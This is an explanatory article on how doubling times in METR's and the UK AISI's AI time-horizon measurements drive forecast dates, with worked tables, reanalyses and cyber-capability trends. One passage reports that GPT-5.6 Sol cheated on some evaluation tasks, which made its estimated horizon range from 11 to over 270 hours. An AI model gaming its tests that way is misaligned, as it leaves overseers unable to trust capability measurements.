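# Choosing a single parameter value for AI forecasts when published estimates disagree

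## How one number sets the date in an AI forecast

Forecasts of AI progress usually give a date, such as the year in which AI systems will be able to do a month's programming work or run most of the research at the companies that build them. Governments, research institutes and AI companies use these dates to plan laws, budgets and safety measures. Forecasters get many of the dates by calculating when growth at a measured rate will reach a chosen level. Researchers have published quite different values for that rate.

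Two forecasters could agree that today's best AI system can, half the time, finish a programming task that takes a skilled person one hour. They could also agree that this task length will grow exponentially at a steady rate, and that policy should change once it reaches 64 hours, a little over a week and a half of full-time work. But if one expects the length to double every seven months and the other every four, the first will put the 64-hour mark three and a half years away and the second will put it two years away.

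Each forecaster has picked a central value, the single number used in a forecast for an uncertain quantity, either as a best guess or as the basis of the main scenario. Here the quantity is a doubling time, which is how long something takes to double. The 64-hour mark is a capability threshold, a level of AI ability specified in a forecast, law or company policy as the point at which something changes. If a ministry planned around one of the two growth curves, that curve would become a policy pathway, a projected course of AI progress that a government or institute uses for planning.

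### What the hours measure

The hours in the example are hours of human work. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, that take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, ran AI systems on the same set, and fitted a curve for each system:

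probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the probability is 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

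The time horizon does not measure how long an AI system can run alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its measurements, states this explicitly. On tasks they can complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people. An agent that solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row has still done only one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could have split the work. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

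The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks on which success varies widely. According to METR's page, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose that the horizon now stands at some present level and doubles every D months. After t months it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power t/D. Setting the result equal to the threshold and solving for t gives

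time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. Going from 1 hour to 64 hours takes six (2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64), so the wait is 42 months if each doubling takes 7 months, or 24 months if each takes 4.

People also quote these rates as growth per year, which makes the same disagreement look larger. A seven-month doubling time means growth of about 3.3x a year (2 to the power 12/7), and a four-month doubling time means 8x. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth at about 3x a year before 2024 and about 10x more recently. Those rates correspond to doubling times of roughly 7.6 and 3.6 months, respectively.

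Each doubling needed to reach the threshold adds three months to the gap between the two forecasters' dates, so they nearly agree about the near future but differ by years on more distant forecasts.

| Threshold, starting from 1 hour | Doublings | Wait at 7 months | Wait at 4 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 8 hours (a working day) | 3 | 21 months | 12 months | 9 months |
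| 64 hours | 6 | 42 months | 24 months | 18 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 7.4 | 52 months | 30 months | 22 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 11 | 77 months | 44 months | 33 months |

In *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant takes the midpoint of a guessed doubling time of three to four months and gets 23.8 months to an AI that can do a month's coding. The participant notes that using the long-run figure of seven months instead, with nothing else changed, would add another two years. Those two years would give anyone drafting a law time for several rounds of consultation instead of one.

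### The other inputs

Four things determine the date: the doubling time, the starting level, the definition of the threshold, and the assumption that the rate stays constant.

If the starting level is wrong by some factor, the forecast date shifts by the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of that factor. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the interval is eleven times the bottom, a difference of three and a half doublings, or two years at seven months per doubling.

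The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level, because the same errors affect every model. If a task suite is easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the growth rate hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals about eight months of growth at a seven-month doubling time. The analysis did not test for one bias that could also affect the doubling time, which would arise if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

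Uncertainty about the starting level matters more as the threshold gets closer. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the present level is 16 hours and the threshold is a working month, only 3.4 doublings remain, and the two forecasters' dates are ten months apart. Uncertainty about the starting level still adds eight months of doubt to the date.

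The threshold depends on how many hours count as "a month of work." Kwa and colleagues use 167 working hours. A forecaster who mistakenly used the 730 hours of a calendar month would add two doublings, or about 15 months at the slower rate. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds two to two and a half doublings. For very long tasks, nobody has settled what the work would consist of. The METR note gives two possible meanings for a three-year horizon. The AI could stand in for someone on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or it could do the whole job independently. According to the note, there is no right answer, because METR's suite has no tasks that involve going back and forth with a person.

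How a forecast defines its milestone can affect the date more than anything else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". The two milestones sound similar, but their median dates are 69 years apart.

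Then there is the constant rate. Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. One of METR's authors, in a comment under *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* on the Alignment Forum, explains that the paper left such a forecast out because it would rest so heavily on prior belief: does the trend speed up by 10% per doubling, or by 20%? The answer matters a good deal. Start with a seven-month doubling and let each later one take 10% less time, and the six doublings to 64 hours take 33 months. At 20% they take 26, which is nearly what the four-month forecaster gets with no acceleration at all. On the 20% assumption, moreover, the doublings crowd together so fast that the horizon becomes infinite after 35 months. The METR note reports that a single parameter of this sort, in a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, can move the arrival of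 an "Automated Coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050. (An Automated Coder is AI good enough that its developer would rather lose its human programmers.)

Growth in time horizon could also slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power, so if computing power grows at half the old rate, the horizon's doubling time doubles. It then uses OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that computing power will keep growing at about the same rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A forecaster who accepts this should use one doubling time for the next couple of years and a longer one after that.

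The most recent evidence points towards acceleration, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Those scores are on a capability index, so converting the 1.9 into a new doubling time requires an assumption about how the index relates to the horizon. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its broader conclusions about risk.

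### Why published values disagree

Published values differ for three reasons: forecasters may be estimating different quantities, estimating the same quantity from different data or periods, or fitting different models to the same data. Identifying the reason before choosing a value is worthwhile because the remedies differ greatly.

Published estimates often use the same name for different quantities. METR's follow-up work on other fields found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, a difference of five to seven doublings. Even within software, the horizon depends on whose working times are used. When Kwa and colleagues tried some of METR's own repair jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and AI performance fitted the contractors' times. Both sets of times are valid, so a planner has to ask which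 kind of work the threshold is about, because an average of the two would not describe either kind.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that records of actual AI use inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than the benchmarks suggest, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR concedes part of this, since its own agents do worse on messy tasks, but Kwa and colleagues did not find a slower trend on the messier half of their tasks. There is fair agreement, then, that horizons are shorter on real work, but not on whether they also grow more slowly. Four or five months of company data are not much to settle that question, though they come from the kind of work most forecasts are meant to cover.

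METR's estimates of the doubling time vary with the period covered, from about seven months for 2019–2025 to markedly shorter values for recent models. A long period gives more data points, but it may average over conditions that no longer hold. Shorter periods reduce that problem but leave less data, and Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it rested on seven frontier models. The tasks have also changed, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) moved the measurements to a revised suite.

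Finally, two analysts can share all their data and still reach different forecasts. METR reports that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). It rejects the S-shaped logistic curve because, with no slowdown yet in the data, small differences would produce wildly different ceilings. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) questions a more basic assumption, the link between how long a task takes a person and how hard it is for an AI. Its refit differs from METR's horizons mainly between 2 and 30 minutes, but the assumption matters more for forecasts, which extend beyond the measured range. The paper argues that there is no prior reason why longer tasks, if someone built them, should follow the roughly linear relationship of the current range, and more measurements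 of short tasks cannot settle whether they would.

### One number, a range or a set of scenarios

Planners have decent reasons to want a single value. A budget needs a year, a statute needs a commencement date, and a written scenario needs an order of events, which is hard to set if the central event might fall anywhere in a decade. A single value is also easy to check later and to blame if it proves wrong.

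In the METR paper, Kwa and colleagues give mid-2029 as their central estimate for a one-month horizon, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 (mid-2031 in the paper's introduction). They say it could come as early as 2027 if the 2024–2025 trend continues. A reader who remembers only "mid-2029" loses that faster trend. Even the interval is too narrow to plan on, because it excludes future changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues say account for most of their uncertainty.

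A range at least lets a planner see whether the dispute matters for the decision at hand. In the earlier example, the threshold is 24 or 42 months away. If a safety measure takes a year to prepare, the work can wait a year under either forecast. If it takes three years, the choice of doubling time determines whether the measure can be ready in time, because the work should have started a year ago under the shorter forecast but can wait six months under the longer one.

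Scenarios can express more than a range because they can vary several inputs together and let the rate change partway. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for plausible, serious contingencies without first agreeing how probable they are. They also recommend setting triggers in advance that would require planners to revise any assumption of slow progress, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own.

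Regular revision seems hard to avoid. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a researcher who had published forecasts for the year on 14 January found the following month that those for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". A trigger has the advantage of needing no doubling time, only a measurement of where AI stands now. But a multiweek project takes 80 hours or more, and METR's measurements stop being reliable at 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

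## How METR's data yield several doubling times

METR's tables contain more than one doubling time. In January 2026, METR estimated it at 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 88.6 days for models since 2024, or roughly six and a half, four and three months. All three calculations include the newest models and differ only in how many older models they include, so a forecaster using METR's data has to choose a start year.

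### From test results to a trend line

The January figures come from 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are very short, 157 are longer software tasks from the HCAST collection, and five are research engineering problems from the RE-Bench set. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, sometimes because too few people succeeded, and relied on an expert's figure instead.

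Each AI model attempts each task, typically eight times, before METR fits the logistic curve described earlier. Tasks from a family of similar ones count for less in the fit. The weight is one over the square root of the family's size, so a task in a family of sixteen has a quarter of the weight of a task on its own. The same curve also yields the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and a shallow curve (a small β) puts the 80% horizon a long way below it.

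METR then plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the line rises by b doublings a day, the doubling time is 1/b days. The earlier curve fitting doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the points to lie along a line, and their closeness to one is a real finding. But the slope still depends on which models are included.

### Two task suites and three starting years

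The doubling time also depends on which tasks METR uses. The January table has two columns because METR had just replaced its original suite of 170 tasks. Brackets show confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Models since | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

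METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Estimated time horizons generally fell for older models and rose for newer ones. They fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. This made the trend steeper, so the estimated doubling time over the same period, from 2023 onwards, fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new suite is better overall, but that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

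The long-run doubling time hardly changed, but METR did not rerun the models from before 2023. It combined the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones, so the 196.5-day estimate uses results from both suites.

The choice of period affects the doubling time more than the sampling error in the long series does. Moving the starting year from 2019 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by 44% on the old suite and by 55% on the new one, whereas the interval around the long-run figure extends only about 15% either way. The sampling error in the figure since 2024 is harder to judge because METR published no interval for it. Comparing the published intervals gives weaker evidence that the period matters. The interval for the long series on the old suite (162 to 223 days) and the interval since 2023 on the new suite (107 to 161 days) are one day short of overlapping, but this comparison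 changes the suite as well as the period. On the old suite alone, the intervals for the two periods overlap heavily.

Readers sometimes confuse the rows. *METR Time Horizons* uses 3.5 months as the recent doubling time, halfway between four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and three months for models from 2025 alone. These appear to be METR's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, each labeled a year too late.

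### Three dates for a month of work

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings. At 196.5 days per doubling, that is 746 days, so the horizon would reach a working month in February 2028. At 130.8 days per doubling it would do so in June 2027, and at 88.6 days in January 2027.

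The earliest and latest dates are thirteen months apart. That gap is modest for AI forecasting because the threshold is near. But this assumes that 12 hours is the right starting point.

### How long is the present horizon?

The 12-hour figure already includes a correction. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep curves, a common statistical technique but a mistake here. According to METR's note, the penalty made every curve a little too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. An error of 20% is about a third of a doubling, which shifts the date by four to nine weeks.

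The estimate for Opus 4.6 is sensitive to such choices because the model is close to the limit of the test. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so there are few failures on long tasks to fix where the curve falls, and results on easy tasks largely determine the estimate. METR's note describes a check in which its author changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was better than its real record, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few odd failures there make the fit shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

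Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Of the curves METR tried, the one that best predicted results on unseen tasks uses the same steepness for every model. METR's figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 under that curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* also found that a shared steepness predicts better than METR's standard fit.

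The choice of tasks matters at least as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from the five RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The note tentatively attributes the drop to the large weight that a handful of tasks carries.

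The measurements of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. With this much noise, the lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimated, so the horizons of the best models probably are too. A rough correction lowers the 12-hour estimate by 25–40%. But in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, counting the people who tried a task and failed raises horizons by 28–47%.

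Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's own interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. This is what it does to the date of a working month:

| Starting level, February 2026 | 196.5 days | 130.8 days | 88.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (bottom of the interval) | October 2028 | November 2027 | April 2027 |
| 7 hours 11 minutes (private tasks only) | July 2028 | September 2027 | March 2027 |
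| 12 hours (METR's estimate) | February 2028 | June 2027 | January 2027 |
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | October 2026 | July 2026 | June 2026 |

At the slowest rate, the interval for the starting level translates into a two-year range of forecast dates. That range is nearly twice the gap between the dates that METR's fastest and slowest rates give for a 12-hour time horizon.

METR's June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the problem worse. The model's estimated time horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how one scores the attempts in which it cheated. The lowest estimate implies that the best AI systems had made no progress since February, while the highest puts them past one working month. Going from 11 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or two and a half years at the slow rate and 13 months at the fast one. Better statistics would not settle which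 estimate to use, because the choice depends on what counts as doing the task. The two higher estimates are also far beyond the 16 hours above which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

### The long record or the recent one

One METR author still prefers the long-run trend, a doubling every six or seven months. In METR's note on the limits of time horizons, he lists this slope among the most important numbers in the original paper, along with the extrapolation to a time horizon of one working month in 2030. He argues that because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, errors such as putting GPT-2's horizon at half a second instead of three seconds have little effect on the slope.

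A trend that begins in 2024 is more sensitive to the adjustments described above than one that begins in 2019, because they mostly affect the newest models, which have far more influence on a short series. People have completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. The same METR author passes on a colleague's warning that if those estimates are systematically wrong, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Lee similarly says that Opus 4.6's jump above the trend could be real or a statistical artefact.

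A less obvious reason to be wary of the 88.6-day doubling time is that some of the speed since 2024 comes from doublings that required unusually little improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models moved through that lower range during 2024. METR puts GPT-4o, released in May, at about 5 minutes on the new suite, while Lee gives 40 minutes for o1, released in December.

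The argument for using only the recent data is that AI companies changed how they make their models. o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Companies train such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace largely to this change. It also notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. If the old process has ended, data from 2019 measure progress under a method that companies no longer use.

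Lee's figures can be used to estimate the doubling time without the cheap stretch. Going from o1 at 40 minutes to Opus 4.6 at 12 hours takes 4.2 doublings in 14 months, or one every 3.4 months. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon is 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time is 4.8 months. Two endpoints are a weak basis for a trend, and o1's horizon is also uncertain. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with a doubling time of seven months, and anyone who uses seven months for the near future is in effect predicting a slowdown.

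*METR Time Horizons* predicted such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up so much of the companies' computing power that they can no longer multiply it cheaply. A commenter under the post thought the slowdown had already begun, because METR's 80% horizons rise steeply until OpenAI's o3 and then return to the earlier slope. But the standard logistic fit tends to underestimate recent models' 80% horizons, which could produce that pattern by itself, and the UK AI Security Institute's own fit to the 80% data gives a doubling time of about four months.

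The faster pace may also be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, since these suit reinforcement learning. AI companies can train on the same kinds of tasks that METR grades automatically. In its update of November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially while models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results make it risky to apply a doubling time from coding to research as a whole, but they do not yield a doubling time for judgment because they concern the level of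 ability rather than its growth. The same article gives the doubling time of METR's earlier plot as four months, whereas the headline figure from Kwa and colleagues was seven, so the more recent figure seems to be the one now in circulation.

### Four curves through the same points

This section has so far assumed that the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with only its slope in doubt. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, examines whether the data support a straight line. It uses a model from educational testing to estimate each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together. In this model, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

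The author then fitted four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A linear rise in ability means ordinary exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic curve accelerates, and a power law can bend either way, though with these data it came out as accelerating. The last shape is an S-curve that levels off. All four fit about equally well, but they imply very different dates for a one-month horizon at 50% success:

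| Shape of growth | Central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 |
| S-curve | almost never | – |

The linear version's doubling time is 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), practically the same as METR's 130.8 days, but its forecast date is 15 months later than the June 2027 worked out above. The reanalysis probably counts a month as 730 calendar hours, which would add nine months, and starts from a lower level because its newest data are for GPT-5.2.

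A member of the METR team replied that the other shapes, except for a power law that bends slightly upwards, would probably not fit the record back to 2019. The author refitted all four to the full data and found them even closer together. The older models do add a visible kink that no single smooth curve follows well, another sign that the process changed. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimated date barely moved from the initial assumption, so the data contain almost no information about it.

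The reanalysis's second claim, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, has held up less well. Its author argues that METR's figure applies to a task of average difficulty for its length, whereas a planner cares about a randomly chosen task, and very hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. The METR team member answered that METR's curve already reflects the full mix of tasks at each length, and the author conceded having misdescribed METR's method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. He suspects that the reanalysis treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The dispute matters a lot to anyone who needs reliable AI. The author says that the correction shifts forecasts by no more than about a year, but in the post's table it delays a one-month horizon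 at 80% by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve.

### If computing power grows more slowly

A theory of what drives the curve might determine its shape if the data cannot. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker start from two equations. In the first, the horizon depends on the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In the second, algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing power, and improvements may get harder to find over time. When computing power grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at a fixed multiple of that rate, so the horizon's growth stays proportional to that of computing power.

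At OpenAI, the horizon and computing power grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so the ratio between the two growth rates is close to one. As a check, the researchers compared small and large versions of two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The horizon rose with training compute roughly as a power law, as the theory requires, with some levelling off at the top. They call this evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

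Under OpenAI's spending plans, as the press reported them in September 2025, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% it arrives seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because that threshold is more doublings away. If the slowdown lengthened the doubling time from 7 months to 14, a threshold two doublings away when the slowdown began would arrive 14 months late, and one five doublings away would arrive 35 months late. If returns to computing power diminish, as the levelling off suggests they may, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon at 50% arrives seven years late instead of two.

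The model's weak point is its assumption that computing power is the only bottleneck. It leaves out AI systems that speed up research by doing researchers' work, and its developers say it stops applying if that process takes over. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. The developers estimate that halving the growth of computing power would then cut the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. A bigger problem is that the model treats the horizon's growth from 2019 to 2025 as constant, while *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth roughly doubled from 2024 without any matching rise in computing power. In its November 2026 report on Anthropic, as quoted by The Indian Express, METR is also confident that the company's recent acceleration did not come from faster scaling of training compute, and attributes most of it to AI. If that is right, a slowdown in spending would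 still delay a one-month horizon, but probably by less than the model predicts.

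## The UK AI Security Institute's doubling time for cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, often before their release, tracks AI's time horizon on hacking, meaning the length of the hacking tasks it can complete. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. Two new models it tested that spring did far better than either estimate implied.

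### Eight months, or less

AISI published the eight-month estimate in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. In early 2023 the best models could handle cyber tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes, and by mid-2025 they could handle tasks that take over an hour. These are 50% time horizons, which AISI calculated with METR's method, using experts' estimates of how long each task takes. In the body of the report, AISI gave the doubling time as roughly eight months "as an estimated upper bound", meaning it thought the time horizon was doubling at least that fast.

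AISI left this qualification out of the report's executive summary. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also left it out, though it kept the caveats that the figure applied to "some cyber tasks" and that the report was not a prediction. Anyone who read only the summary or the press release would have mistaken eight months for AISI's best guess, when AISI had offered it as the slow end of what was likely.

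Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, had already applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks and found a shorter doubling time of about five months. He called the work a rough research note, so AISI had some reason to prefer its own tests, but his result is more consistent with eight months as an "upper bound" than as a central value.

### What the 4.7 months measure

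AISI published the February estimate in May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It covers models since late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, while the December report described progress since early 2023. It also uses 80% reliability instead of 50%, but AISI says it had found eight months at both levels in November, so this does not explain the shorter doubling time. The later start may explain part of it, since METR's doubling time also shortens when older models are excluded. If so, progress sped up around the end of 2024 rather than in the three months between AISI's two estimates. AISI calls the change an acceleration without distinguishing between these two possibilities.

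In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target, for instance by attacking a web application or working out how a program functions from its compiled code. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. For example, AISI estimates that, with that limit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite.

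The token limit is low compared with those in AISI's other tests, which allowed 50 million tokens on expert-level hacking challenges and up to 100 million in simulated company networks, where performance was still rising at the limit. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research measured the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The increase is 1.8 doublings, or about eight months of progress at AISI's 4.7-month rate.

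The fixed token limit probably makes progress look slower, and the doubling time longer, than it really is, because AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens. AISI kept the limit anyway because without it the models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon.

The suite also has only six tasks that take eight hours or more. The longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for any of the six.

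### Why a stable estimate failed

AISI had only a few models to fit its trend to, so it checked how much the result depended on any one of them. It recalculated the doubling time with each model left out in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Recalculating the doubling time with each model removed in turn shows that the 4.7-month estimate does not depend on one unusual model. But when several models lie close to a line, removing any one of them hardly changes the slope, and this would be true whether the next model fell on the line or far above it. The check also can't reveal an error that affects all the models, such as a token limit that is too low, because every recalculation contains the same error. The resulting range of 4.1 to 5.0 months should therefore not be read as a range for future progress.

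Suppose a planner had made that mistake, and wanted to know when AI would be able to do eight-hour cyber tasks with 80% reliability. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours is a thirtyfold increase, or 4.9 doublings. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, which gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Origin | Wait | Eight-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | November 2025 estimate | 39 months | January 2029 |
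| 5.0 months | Slowest result with one model left out | 25 months | October 2027 |
| 4.7 months | February 2026 estimate | 23 months | August 2027 |
| 4.1 months | Fastest result with one model left out | 20 months | June 2027 |

By mid-May 2026, AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within the token limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt within the limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. On these results, AI had reached the eight-hour mark more than a year before the earliest date in the table and more than two and a half years before the latest.

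Some of that error could come from the starting point, because AISI used Sonnet 4.5 to illustrate the measure and another model may have been better at hacking in September 2025. But the 4.7-month rate would give the right date only if the best model had an 80% horizon of about 2.6 hours by then. That is hard to believe, because AISI's December report put even the 50% horizon at little more than an hour in mid-2025.

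The small number of long tasks is a better reason for caution. A model that can do 80% of all possible tasks of this length, and always fails the others, would have a 26% chance (0.8 to the power 6) of passing all six if AISI picked six at random. A perfect score on six tasks is therefore good evidence of a large jump, but weaker evidence that the 80% horizon has passed any exact number of hours.

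AISI did not calculate a new doubling time from the jump. An increase from 16 minutes to eight hours in under eight months implies a doubling every six or seven weeks, but this estimate uses only two models, and the suite has no tasks long enough to show where the newer one begins to fail. AISI said in May that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. In July, it described them as among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing.

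AISI's later results make an isolated break less likely. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had again expected slower progress than it got, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes it as seeing "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow down. Still, success on one network with no human defenders does not give a doubling time, and AISI does not use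 its simulated networks to estimate time horizons.

### Does METR's data confirm the estimate?

AISI describes its cyber estimate as close to the doubling time it calculated from METR's data on software tasks. It fitted its own trend to METR's 80% horizons for frontier models from OpenAI's o1-preview onwards and got 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

The agreement between the two estimates carries some weight because AISI and METR use different tasks and different human times, so an error in one set of timings would not affect the other. But the estimates are less independent than this suggests. AISI took its method from METR, both test leading models from the same few companies, and AISI made both fits, each starting in late 2024. If the length of a task for humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI, both estimates are less reliable. The agreement supports a claim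 about the past, which is that the length of tasks AI could do on such tests doubled every four to five months between late 2024 and early 2026.

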